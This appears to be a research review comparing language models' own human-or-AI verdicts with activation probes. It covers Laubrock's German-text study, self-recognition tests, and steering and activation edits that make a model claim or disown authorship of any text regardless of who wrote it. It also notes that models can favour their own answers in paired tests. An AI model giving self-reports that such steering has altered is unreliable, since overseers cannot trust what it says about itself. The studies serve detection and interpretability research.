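Llama-2-13B tends to answer "no" whatever the text, so it leans towards "human" when asked whether an AI wrote it. Baidya and colleagues instead asked this model and the two larger Qwen models whether a human had written the text, so that "no" meant AI. They also averaged the scores for "yes" and "no" over 50 prompts and subtracted these averages from each text's scores. They credit both corrections for the improvement over an earlier version of their procedure, which had given Llama-2-13B AUCs between 0.363 and 0.705.

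The subtraction can't have improved the AUC for one-word answers, because it shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount. The gain must come from the reversed question or from some other change to the procedure. If the question is responsible, its wording affects both how readily the model answers "AI" and which texts it judges to be machine-made. Because of the reversal, different models answered different questions, so the table is only a rough guide to which model judges best.

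Labelled examples lowered the AUC of every model with at least seven billion parameters, and of GPT-4o-mini. With examples, Qwen2.5-14B tended to rank the HC3 texts in the wrong order. Its AUC was 0.32, too far below 0.5 to be chance with 200 texts. TinyLlama did better with examples on both collections, which contradicts Baidya and colleagues' conclusion that examples reduce performance at every scale.

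The evidence on whether reasoning helps is also mixed. In Baidya and colleagues' results, it raised the AUC in four of ten comparisons and lowered it in six, though they say it gives the "largest and most consistent gains". The highest AUC, 0.90 for Llama-2-13B with reasoning, comes from only 30 texts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to 1, so the improvement over the same model's 0.81 without reasoning may be due to chance.

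These reasoning prompts also list features of machine text, such as tidy structure, polished vocabulary and a lack of personal opinions. GPT-4o-mini received a similar list even when the researchers didn't ask for reasons. It scored each text from 0 to 10 on seven features, and its verdict was the mean score. This gave the highest AUCs in the "question only" column, but no other model received that prompt, so the high AUCs could be due to the list, the model or both. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a sentence of evidence before each score made it less accurate.

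### Choosing between two texts

A judge's bias towards answering "human" or "AI" doesn't affect its accuracy if it sees one text of each kind and has to pick the human one. Abbas (2025) tested GPT-4o this way in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*. The model read a 500-word passage by a person and two possible continuations, one by the same person and one by a language model. The share of correct choices is comparable to an AUC, except that the opening passage gives GPT-4o a sample of the author's style, which it lacks when judging a single text.

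The comparison method uses style embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to summarise how a text is written. It picks the continuation whose vector is closer to the opening passage's vector. The table shows the share of correct choices when GPT-4o itself wrote the machine continuations, with 100 pairs per genre.

| Genre | Style embeddings | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% |
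| Academic articles | 55% | 73% |
| News | 84% | 67% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% |
| TV and film scripts | 95% | 68% |
| Podcast transcripts | 100% | 33% |
| All genres | 82% | 68% |

GPT-4o does better than the embeddings on fiction and academic prose, and Abbas takes this as a sign that GPT-4o is sensitive to meaning. The novels and stories come from Project Gutenberg, a public archive of old books, so GPT-4o may have seen the real continuations in training, which could also explain the fiction result. On continuations by Llama-70B, GPT-4o gets 85% correct overall and the embeddings get 81%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

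On podcasts, GPT-4o mistook its own continuation for the real transcript in two-thirds of pairs. This is reliably worse than guessing, and a bias towards one label can't explain it. GPT-4o must have treated some feature of the real transcripts as a sign of machine authorship, or some feature of its own text as a sign of human authorship.

### Which way each model leans

Yuan and colleagues had 15 models judge the same 1,000 human texts and 15,000 machine texts, 1,000 from each of the 15 models. For each pairing of judge and generator they report the accuracy A and the F1 score. F1 combines the share of machine texts that the judge finds with the share of its "machine" verdicts that are correct. As the two classes are equally large, the hit rate H and false-alarm rate FA follow from these figures:

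H = F1 · (1 − A) / (1 − F1)

FA = H − (2A − 1).

The table applies these formulas to seven of the judges. Each figure is the approximate share of texts that the judge called machine-made.

| Judge | Human texts | GPT-3.5's texts | Claude Opus 4.7's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45% | 66% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 97% | 63% |
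| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 94% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2% | 75% | 65% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B were both released in 2024, but they have opposite biases. Qwen labels almost every text as human, while Llama mislabels more than half of the human texts as machine-written. GPT-4o separates GPT-3.5's texts from human ones quite well, with a d' of about 2, but its accuracy is only 77% because it labels texts as machine-written too readily.

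DeepSeek-V3 calls Claude Opus 4.7's texts machine-made less often than it calls the human texts machine-made. A new threshold wouldn't correct that. DeepSeek-V3 appears to associate machine text with features that are less common in Opus 4.7's writing than in the human texts.

The eight judges from 2026 are much better. Their average accuracies range from 84% to 99%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the most accurate, and they wrongly flag 3.6% of the human texts on average. The human texts come from a public benchmark, though, so some of these models may have seen them in training.

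Models are not consistently better or worse at recognising machine text when they wrote it themselves. Of the 15 models, four did significantly better on their own texts than on texts by models of the same generation, and three did significantly worse. This comparison doesn't support the more general claim by Baidya and colleagues that a model cannot reliably detect its own outputs. They base that claim on Mistral-7B, for which they report AUCs between 0.363 and 0.540 without breaking them down by prompt or collection.

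A model's lean can also change with the genre. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026), Claude Haiku wrongly flagged about 4% of the human text in reports as AI-written, but 47% in abstracts. In a collection that mixes genres, this can also affect how the model ranks the texts.

### Threshold and sensitivity in four commercial models

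Laubrock's pilot study separates the two kinds of error that current chatbots make. It uses German chat messages that students wrote for a course, and messages on the same topics by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The two models wrote some of their messages by imitating a student's other messages, then revised them after other students pointed out what still sounded like AI. Those two models and two smaller ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every message with five versions of the prompt and rated their confidence.

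No model labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI with any version of the prompt. Even if a model had labelled every student message as human, its average accuracy over the two classes would have been at most 58%. GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own messages and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Judged by their verdicts, all four models look equally unable to do the task.

The confidence ratings show large differences between them. The table also gives the corresponding d' values, and the ranges cover the five prompts.

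| Model | AUC of confidence ratings | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.47 to 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 to 0.73 | 0.11 to 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.20 to 0.34 | −1.19 to −0.58 |

Claude Opus 4.6 errs mainly because its threshold for answering "AI" is too high. Its confidence that a message is human is usually lower when a machine wrote the message, but rarely low enough for it to answer "AI". If its ratings followed two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy between 64% and 82%, depending on the prompt. The messages and the model were the same throughout, so this range also shows how much the prompt's wording matters.

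GPT-5.4-mini has a sensitivity problem. Its ratings respond to some difference between the students' messages and the machine messages, but in the wrong direction, placing the students' messages closer to "AI". Under the same assumption, no threshold would bring its accuracy above 50%. The messages do contain usable cues, since people in a separate experiment told them apart with an AUC of 0.82.

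### Models released since mid-2026

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. They note that earlier work, including a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues, had found prompted models biased towards one label and less accurate than trained detectors. They prompted the models to list key observations with quotations, weigh the evidence, and estimate from 0 to 1 how much of the prose an AI produced. They counted an estimate of at least 0.5 as "AI".

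The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on a sample of 860 texts from public datasets. The last column covers texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. Pangram and ProseLens are trained detectors, and Pangram is a commercial product.

| Judge | Human text | Fully machine text | Human ideas, machine prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 81.2 |
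| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6 | 98.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6 | 96.5 | 78.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 98.7 | 95.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (open) | 99.6 | 89.5 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 85.6 | 89.5 | 53.4 |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100.0 | 96.5 | – |
| ProseLens | 100.0 | 93.4 | 48.2 |

On a larger set of about 36,000 texts, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. Models have only recently become this accurate. On the smaller sample, average accuracy on prose rises from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The low scores in the last column come partly from the labels, because some datasets label a human text as machine-written after a model has changed only about 2% of its words.

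Since most of these texts are public, Desai and colleagues checked whether the models might have memorised them. On 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The models also agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of 1,000 new news articles. This check is weaker because it treats Pangram's labels as correct, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram.

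A date in the text can show that it is older than language models, and Claude Opus 5.5 cites such a date in 9.5% of its explanations for human texts. But the dates seem to have little effect on the verdict. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated texts to 2026, each of the three strongest models in this test changed at most four of its verdicts on the prose. Explanations are also a poor guide to what decides the verdicts of older models. Yuan and colleagues found that Mixtral, from 2024, mentions coherence in 83% of its explanations when it correctly identifies machine text and in 86% when it mistakes machine text for human.

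These results don't contradict Laubrock's pilot, because the tasks are so different. Laubrock cut every chat message to 25 words, and many of the messages were generated to sound like a particular student. The pilot also predates the models in the table, so it doesn't show how well they would judge such messages.

The best models in the table are closed, so outsiders cannot record their activations. But Qwen3.8 27B can be downloaded, and it is smaller than Qwen-32B, which Quaremba and colleagues have already probed. Its verdicts are correct for nearly all human texts and nine in ten fully machine-written ones, so a probe could improve on them much less than on the verdicts of the small models of 2024. But Desai and colleagues let their models reason before answering, so these figures may not carry over to log-odds read directly after the question.

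## How large is the gap when one model is measured both ways on the same texts?

Laubrock measured both probes and the models' own verdicts, using six small open models and three collections of German text. The probes had a median d' of 1.35, 2.66 and 3.70 on the three collections. The models' verdicts had medians between −0.30 and 0.01, no better than guessing. Quaremba and colleagues trained probes but didn't ask the probed model for a verdict, and Desai and colleagues collected verdicts but didn't look at activations, so neither study measured this gap.

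### Three collections of German text

A model may recognise a text from its training data and call it human without detecting anything about its style. To prevent this, Laubrock looked for human texts that the models were unlikely to have seen.

The chat messages, which the pilot study also used, are the safest in this respect, because nobody had published the students' originals. Each student wrote up to five, and the prompts for the machine messages described an imagined private group chat. Human and machine messages differed in length, so Laubrock dropped those under 25 words and cut the rest to 25. That left 61 student messages and 239 machine messages, about four for each original. Revising the imitations after the students' feedback did not make the task harder for the models, and each model's AUC on the unrevised versions differed by at most 0.04.

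The newspaper collection starts from 14 articles by one local journalist. As far as Laubrock knows, they were never available digitally. A locally run model extracted each article's topic, key facts and length, and GPT-5.4 wrote new articles containing the same facts. Some of these also imitated the journalist's style, and a final revision removed nine features that students had named as signs of AI, such as dashes and lists of exactly three items. The experiment used 103 segments, 38 of them human-written, each with its headline.

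The third collection pairs the summaries printed in 119 textbook chapters on biology, psychology and business administration with ChatGPT 5.3's summaries of the same chapters. Since these books are in print, the models' training data may include the human summaries. Only the chat messages are certain to be absent from that data.

Laubrock groups each original with its machine versions and never splits a group between training and test texts. As a result, each of the ten test parts of the newspaper collection contains only one or two articles. In the chat messages, one student could still appear in several groups, so a classifier might benefit from having seen that student's style in training. Laubrock checked this with a classifier based on word frequencies, which had a d' of 1.73 with the usual groups and 1.79 when all of a student's messages stayed together.

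### Six models in two versions

A base model has only been pretrained to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Laubrock compared the base and post-trained versions of six models: Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B (Google), Qwen3 8B (Alibaba), OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B (Allen Institute for AI), and Apertus 1.5 8B (Swiss AI Initiative). The post-trained OLMo 3 is the version its developers optimised for explicit reasoning.

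Every model received the same plain prompt for a one-word answer. The post-trained models also received the question in their chat format, which included the markers that separate the user's message from the reply and a short instruction that the model evaluates texts. Base models can't use this format, so only the plain prompt allows a fair comparison between base and post-trained models.

Like Quaremba and colleagues, Laubrock fits a penalised logistic regression to principal components, in this case computed from the standardised vectors at the last position of the prompt. Laubrock chooses the strength of the penalty by a second round of cross-validation within the training texts. The fit gives both classes equal weight, because otherwise the 239 machine messages would outweigh the 61 human ones. The standardisation and the principal components used all the training texts, including those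 reserved for choosing the penalty. Recomputing them separately within each inner split changed the probes' d' on the chats by only −0.03 on average.

### The scores side by side

The probe figures below come from a layer two thirds of the way through each network, about layer 21 in a 32-layer model. The answer figures cover both versions of all six models with the plain prompt. The AUCs correspond to the median d' values.

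| Texts | Probe d', median (range) | Answer d', median (range) | Probe AUC | Answer AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 (0.95 to 1.80) | −0.30 (−0.81 to 0.28) | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 (1.65 to 3.14) | −0.05 (−1.01 to 0.60) | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 (2.36 to 3.73) | 0.01 (−0.49 to 1.64) | 0.996 | 0.50 |

The median d' is higher for the probes than for the answers by about 1.6 on the chats, 2.7 on the newspaper segments and 3.7 on the textbook summaries. In every collection, even the weakest probe did better than the best answers. This is still true with the chat format, where the highest d' for the answers in any collection was 0.27, for Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries.

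Comparing the gap across collections requires care because, with so few texts, d' cannot exceed 3.14 for the newspaper segments or 3.73 for the textbook summaries. Some probes reached these limits, so the true gap in those two collections could be larger than measured. The chat probes scored well below their limit, so the cap hardly affects the gap there.

Individual models vary a good deal around the medians:

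| Texts | Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 | −0.81 | −1.09 |
| Chats | Qwen3 8B | −0.68 | −0.80 | −0.76 |
| Chats | OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| News | Gemma 3 12B | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| News | Qwen3 8B | −0.36 | −1.01 | −1.30 |
| News | OLMo 3 7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | −0.23 |
| Textbook | Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
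| Textbook | Qwen3 8B | 0.55 | −0.02 | −0.27 |
| Textbook | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The base version of Gemma 3 12B is the clear exception. Its d' of 1.64 on the textbook summaries corresponds to an AUC of 0.88, which would be respectable for a detector that has seen no labelled examples. But it ranks the newspaper segments at chance and tends to rank the chats in the wrong order, so it can't recognise machine text in general. Scores are lower after post-training in most cases.

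The probes read the same position that produces the model's answer, and those in the last third of the layers could still decode authorship, so the information had not been lost before it got there.

### Answers in the wrong order

Eleven of the twelve d' values for the chats are negative with the plain prompt. Some are close enough to zero that they could be due to chance, but others are not. Post-trained Qwen3 has a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.24. Given a random journalist's segment and a random machine segment, Qwen3 would give the journalist's the higher log-odds for "AI" about three times out of four. The Gemma 3 models and Qwen3 also ranked the chats below chance when Laubrock paraphrased the question and when the question came before the text.

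In 23 of the 36 conditions with the plain prompt, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, must then be close to 50%, however it ranks the texts. The negative d' describes the preference behind these nearly constant answers and does not mean that the models gave mostly wrong answers.

A negative d' does not prove that a model represents authorship correctly and then reverses it. A probe trained on the newspaper segments also ranks the chats in the wrong order, so a judge that applies the same criterion for machine text everywhere can do well on one collection and badly on another.

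### The order of the two options

A model's answer can depend on the order of the options. On the chats, the base version of OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89% of the texts with one order and for none with the other, so testing only one order would have given a misleading picture of the model's bias.

Changing the order mainly affects where the threshold lies. It moved the criterion by 0.78 on average over all models and collections, and by 3.11 in the OLMo 2 base model. It changed d', the measure of sensitivity, by 0.16 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down, which is about a tenth of the gap on the chats. d' would not change if the order shifted every text's log-odds by the same amount, but the shift is not quite uniform, so averaging over both orders matters.

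Laubrock also tried to move the threshold by telling the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were machine-made. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. The average change in d' was 0.14, again with no consistent direction. A badly placed threshold therefore explains why so many of the visible answers were constant, but it doesn't explain the gap between probes and answers.

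### How much of the gap comes from the labels

Laubrock put labelled examples in some prompts, which gave the models a little of the advantage that probes get from training on labelled texts. The examples came from other source groups or, for the chats, from other students. Each condition used four different sets of examples, because models can be sensitive to the label of the last example in the prompt.

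Two examples hardly helped, but sixteen reliably raised d' in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. On the chats, the base version of Gemma 3 4B improved from −0.21 to 0.48 and that of Qwen3 from −0.68 to 0.15. The post-trained versions also improved but remained below zero, at −0.27 and −0.17 respectively. The highest of these scores, 0.48, is about half the d' of the weakest probe on the same messages.

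A detector trained on other texts gives a better idea of how much training on labels from the same collection helps. Laubrock ran EditLens, a detector built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on English texts from outside these collections to estimate how much of a text an AI had edited. Its AUC was 0.99 on the textbook summaries, 0.73 on the newspaper segments and 0.57 on the chats, which correspond to d' values of about 3.3, 0.9 and 0.2.

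When the models' median answers are compared with EditLens instead of the probes, the gap on the textbook summaries is still about 3.3, but it shrinks from 2.7 to 0.9 on the newspaper segments and from 1.6 to 0.5 on the chats. Much of the probes' lead on the chats therefore seems to depend on training with labelled chats. The language may also have reduced EditLens's accuracy, though it performed well on German textbooks. The textbook result is the strongest evidence that the models' answers really do fall short, because a detector trained without examples from that collection separates the classes almost perfectly, while most of the models do no better than chance.

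People do about as well on the chats as the probes do, since their AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a d' of 1.3.

### The same comparison on public data

Laubrock also applied the same two measurements to judgments for which the texts are public. One is whether a hotel review is genuine, tested on 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half by guests and half by paid writers who had never stayed there. The prompt, in English, explains both classes. In the six post-trained models, d' was between 2.49 and 2.79 for the probes and between 0.00 and 0.86 for the models' answers. The gap within each model was between 1.7 and 2.7, comparable to the gaps for authorship.

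The other judgment is whether a statement of fact is true, tested on 748 pairs of a true and a false statement. The gap in the post-trained models was only 0.2 to 0.5. The probes had d' values between 1.64 and 2.26, lower than on the reviews, and the models' answers had values between 1.34 and 1.97. The answers were therefore nearly as accurate as the probes for facts, though not for reviews or authorship, which shows that training a probe on labelled examples doesn't automatically produce a large gap. Laubrock also tested negated statements, on which several base models showed a large gap that post-training mostly closed.

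These results make it less likely that the authorship gap comes from an error in the procedure or from the use of German, but they cannot confirm the authorship figures.

### How far the result can be trusted

The study is a single-author preprint, and its authorship texts are not public. The chat messages could become public later if the students consent, but nobody has asked them yet. Laubrock has published the code and tables of results, but not the scores of individual texts, because their identifiers refer to unpublished material. So outsiders can inspect how the code computes d' but cannot recompute any of the authorship values.

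This makes the accuracy of the labels important. Laubrock confirmed that every human chat message matches a student's submission and that every machine message came from the generation procedure. It is impossible to tell whether a student used an AI tool to write a message. A few such cases would make the probe look worse too, so they are unlikely to explain its lead.

AI tools also did much of the work. Coding agents running Claude models helped write and run the analyses, and GLM and DeepSeek models contributed further analyses. Claude also helped plan the analyses and draft the paper, and reviewed drafts as a referee in separate sessions. Laubrock designed the study, made the decisions about analysis and interpretation, and takes responsibility for the content. The project's public records include the history of the analyses, which makes the process easier to follow. But Claude's reviews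 don't replace an independent review, because models from the same family helped write the paper.

The newspaper results are based on particularly little material. The 103 segments come from only 14 articles, and segments of one article resemble each other, so they carry much less information than 103 separate articles would. Laubrock warns that the confidence intervals for this collection are probably too narrow. They also don't account for differences between journalists, since one person wrote all the human articles.

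All the authorship prompts were in German, and some of the models had little training in answering German questions. For OLMo 2, only 992 of the 939,344 conversations used in the first stage of post-training are in German. The hotel reviews show that a similar gap can occur in English, but Laubrock did not test authorship with English prompts.

How far the result generalises depends most on model size. The largest model tested has 12 billion parameters, and Laubrock expects that the below-chance rankings might be weaker or absent in larger ones. Desai and colleagues provide some support for this, since accuracy at judging who wrote a text and who supplied its ideas correlated at 0.94 with a general index of capability across their 61 models. Their models could also reason before answering, which Laubrock's could not. Asking one strong model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to write down observations raised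 its accuracy at judging the source of the ideas by more than ten points on texts that combined human ideas with machine prose.

Probes are already accurate on small models, so they have less room to improve than the model's own verdicts. The gap is therefore likely to be smaller in the strongest models, at least on long texts. No known study has measured the gap in those models, and Quaremba and colleagues did not systematically study how probes change with model size.

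No other known study scores both probes and human-or-AI verdicts on the same texts. There have been no known replies to Laubrock or attempts to repeat the experiment since the preprint appeared on 19 November 2026.

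## Does the gap also appear when a model is asked whether it wrote the text itself?

The gap also appears when models are asked whether they wrote a text themselves, at least in small open models. Their answers are at best moderately better than chance, while classifiers trained on their activations in some cases separate their texts from human ones almost perfectly. The evidence is weaker than Laubrock's. Only one known study scores a classifier and the answers on the same texts, and it counts right and wrong replies, so a badly placed threshold may explain part of the gap it finds.

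Self-recognition means telling one's own output from text by people or by other models. If all the other texts are by people, a model can answer correctly just by detecting machine-made text, without knowing anything about its own style. To show knowledge of its own style, it must also answer "no" to text by other models, but many tests don't include such text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark that treats self-recognition as a minimal form of self-awareness, pairs a model's continuation of a passage with the human original. The probes in *LLM Self-Recognition* were also trained only on human texts and the probed model's own, and the Llama probes then accepted another model's summaries as readily as the probed model's own.

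### One text or two

Researchers ask the question in two ways. In individual presentation, the model sees one text and says whether it wrote it. In paired presentation, it sees two texts and picks the one it wrote. A bias towards one answer doesn't matter in paired presentation, as with GPT-4o's choices between two continuations, but the model can use any difference between the texts, such as length.

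Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own texts from others with "non-trivial accuracy" and no special training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting later results. With different prompts, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because models chose the answer they rated best, whoever had written it. Laine and colleagues found that only some models performed clearly above chance. Davidson and colleagues' result suggests that a model that usually rates its own answers higher could pass a paired test without self-recognition, because the answer it rates best would usually be its own.

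### Llama-3-8B's answers about its own texts

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, used both forms of presentation. They tested the post-trained version of Llama-3-8B on four collections:

- CNN contains news articles with highlights of three or four short sentences.
- XSUM contains BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.
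- DOLLY contains summaries of Wikipedia articles and information extracted from them.
- SAD contains longer passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU AI Act, which the model had to continue.

The prompt included the source text and the writing instructions, so the model could judge the choice of content as well as the style.

When the model saw one text at a time, the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "Yes" after each text. They counted a trial as correct if "Yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the other author's. Like an AUC, this score doesn't depend on the model's threshold for answering "Yes".

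The table gives these scores as percentages, with human texts as the comparison. The perplexity column shows how often the model's own text had the lower perplexity, which is the score you would get by always choosing the lower-perplexity text. Those figures come from the paired experiment, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Texts | Post-trained model | Base model | Perplexity | Post-trained model, no context |
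|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2 | 50.0 | 80 | 53.2 |
| XSUM | 61.0 | 50.3 | 54 | 40.6 |
| DOLLY | 52.3 | 49.5 | 64 | 52.2 |
| SAD | 65.8 | 48.5 | 99 | 65.6 |
| Quora answers | – | – | – | 62.3 |

The best score with context, 65.8%, corresponds to a d' of about 0.6. The p-values imply about 400 pairs per collection, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The DOLLY result is therefore consistent with chance, while the other three are reliably above it.

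Without the source text and instructions, the model still does well above chance on the longer texts (about 400 tokens). On XSUM's single sentences it does worse than chance, so "Yes" tends to be more probable after the human summaries. The probe in *LLM Self-Recognition*, which used the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUC of 0.99 on BBC summaries without the article. This suggests a gap at least as large as the one Laubrock found for human-or-AI verdicts, but the comparison is not controlled because the two studies used different prompts and somewhat different texts.

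### What the answers depend on

Length was a confound in the paired experiment. The model's CNN and XSUM summaries were typically one and a half times as long as the human ones, and the model used this difference to choose between them. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones, though less well in most cases. It largely or entirely lost the ability to tell its own texts from those of other assistants, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

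This last result makes it doubtful that the model knows its own style specifically. Ackerman and Panickssery explain the result by proposing that post-training gives assistants a similar style, which distinguishes them from people but not from one another. If so, a model that has learned its own style has mostly learned the style assistants share, and comparing its text with human text can't show which of the two it recognizes.

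Perplexity would have identified the model's own text more accurately than the model did on three of the four collections. On SAD, choosing the text with the lower perplexity would have been right 99% of the time. But across all comparisons, the correlation between perplexity and the model's choices was at most 0.16, and usually in the wrong direction. A model's next-word probabilities can therefore contain a strong cue to its own authorship that has almost no influence on its answer.

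A model can use a real cue and still get the answer wrong, as the base model did with length. Its CNN and XSUM texts were longer than the human ones, but it treated greater length as a sign that someone else had written the text. It did better on these two collections after the researchers removed the length difference. The post-trained model associated greater length with its own texts, which was usually correct. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that it had probably learned during post-training what its output looks like.

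Another possible explanation is that post-training also teaches a model to answer questions about "you", which a base model has little reason to interpret as referring to itself. The base model might therefore fail because of the question even if it has the information. Performance improved after post-training here, whereas most of Laubrock's human-or-AI scores were lower.

### A direction that controls the answer

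Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to claiming authorship. They started with 734 pairs of model and human texts that the model had judged correctly and confidently. They asked the model about each text again, offering answers such as "A) Someone else" and "B) Me", and varied the wording and switched the letters. The model was right about 68% of the time, and it was right about both texts in 290 pairs.

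The researchers used these 290 pairs to compute the mean activations for the model's own texts and for the human texts, at each layer and each of the last ten positions. They subtracted one mean from the other and scaled the difference to length 1. They also removed components that encode the form of the answer, such as "A" against "B" or "Yes" against "No". The most useful vector came from the position just before the answer. A tool that translates vectors into words associates the vector's positive direction with "my", "I" and "match", and its negative direction with "their", "different" and "other".

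The vector was computed only from pairs that the model had judged correctly, so it had answered "me" for all its own texts and "someone else" for all the human ones. The difference between the means therefore reflects both who wrote the text and what the model was about to answer. Comparing the model's own texts that it attributed to itself with those it attributed to someone else would isolate the effect of the answer, because the model wrote both groups.

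Steering means adding the vector to the model's activations while it generates its answer. At layers 14 to 16 of 32, adding a moderate multiple of the vector makes the model claim that it wrote almost every text, and subtracting it makes the model disown almost every text, regardless of who wrote them. Asked about a news report on election lawsuits, the unsteered model suggests that a journalist wrote it, while the steered one answers, "I think that I wrote this!" In one test, steering also made the model identify itself as Optimus Prime, a humanoid robot made by Tesla.

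The effect is fairly specific. Adding the layer-16 vector did not make the model answer "yes" more often in an unrelated task about recognising people's names. Subtracting it had a modest effect, which Ackerman and Panickssery attribute to an overlap between "not me" and negation in general.

Steering shows that the vector can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses it. To test this, the researchers removed the vector's contribution from the activations h by replacing h with

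h − (v · h) v,

where v is the vector at length 1. Removing it at the answer position reduced the probability of claiming a text from about 50% to less than 30%. The reduction again did not depend on the true author, so the vector contributes to claims of authorship whether they are right or wrong.

In another experiment, the researchers added the vector to the activations at every token of the text under judgment, but not at the answer position. This made the model more likely to say it had written the text, and subtracting the vector made it less likely. In paired presentation, where neither answer means "I wrote it", the same method could switch the model's choice from one text to the other. The answer must therefore depend on information that later computation takes from the text positions.

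But the text itself affects the answer much less than these artificial changes do. The model's activations lie slightly further along the vector when it reads its own texts than when it reads human ones. Among SAD texts that the model wrote, the correlation between activation along the vector and the probability of claiming authorship is only 0.108, so the activation accounts for about 1% of the variation in the answers (0.108² ≈ 0.012). For the Quora texts, the paper gives a correlation of −0.141 and labels it as applying to the model's own texts. If both the label and the sign are correct, this contradicts the claimed relationship.

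Removing the vector while the model reads a text also has little effect. When the model was shown one text at a time, removing the vector made the correct answer less probable in 56% of SAD trials and 58% of Quora trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Ackerman and Panickssery did not expect the model to depend more strongly on the vector, because a vector built from a few hundred short texts can't contain every sign of authorship.

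The vector seems to respond to assistant style. The texts that activate it most are cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end are unpleasant or technical. The response to text is strongest in layers 4 to 6, and it also occurs in the base model, even with no question in the prompt. Between layers 14 and 16, the vector's activation at the answer position becomes strongly correlated with the answer, but only in the post-trained model. So the base model's activations already differ between own and human texts, but its answers don't reflect the difference.

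### An edit that supplies the answer

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, say that they can make a model express self-recognition that its answers normally don't show. They gave three open models, each with about eight billion parameters, one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. The texts were answers to questions from HC3, written by people, by ChatGPT and by the three models. Each cell gives the model's accuracy before and then after they edited its activations.

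| Model asked | Own or human | Own or ChatGPT | Own or Qwen | Own or Llama | Own or DeepSeek | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 / 99.5 | 32.9 / 94.3 | – | 31.9 / 65.7 | 46.7 / 73.5 | 39.4 / 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 / 67.3 | 50.0 / 76.1 | 49.7 / 63.5 | – | 50.0 / 60.0 | 48.7 / 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 63.6 / 98.3 | 38.2 / 95.0 | 45.4 / 86.3 | 48.0 / 72.5 | – | 48.8 / 88.0 |

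Accuracies near 33% are odd because, with equally many texts of each kind, a model that always gave the same answer would be right half the time. Either Qwen often confuses its own texts with other authors' in a consistent way, or some replies contained neither answer and counted as errors. The log-odds could help decide between these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues scored only the replies.

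Their method begins with a classifier. They take the last token's vector from the final layer, after the question, for labelled texts by the model and by the other author. For each group, a singular value decomposition finds the 64 directions that account for most of the vectors' length. These directions form the columns of the matrices V_self and V_other. A new text with vector h gets two scores,

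E_self = ‖V_selfᵀ h‖ and E_other = ‖V_otherᵀ h‖,

which measure how much of h lies within each group's 64 directions. The classifier chooses the group with the higher score. Because the scores depend on squared terms, it isn't a linear probe, but a simpler rule that compares each vector with the centre of each group does almost as well. It averages 80.4% for Qwen, compared with 83.3%.

The edit then uses the classifier's decision. Let w_self and w_other be the output layer's weight vectors for the two answer words. If the classifier has chosen "self", Zhou and colleagues add 100 times w_self, scaled to length 1, to h. If it has chosen "other", they add the same multiple of w_other. In the first case, the log-odds for "self" increase by

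100 · (‖w_self‖ − ‖w_other‖ cos θ),

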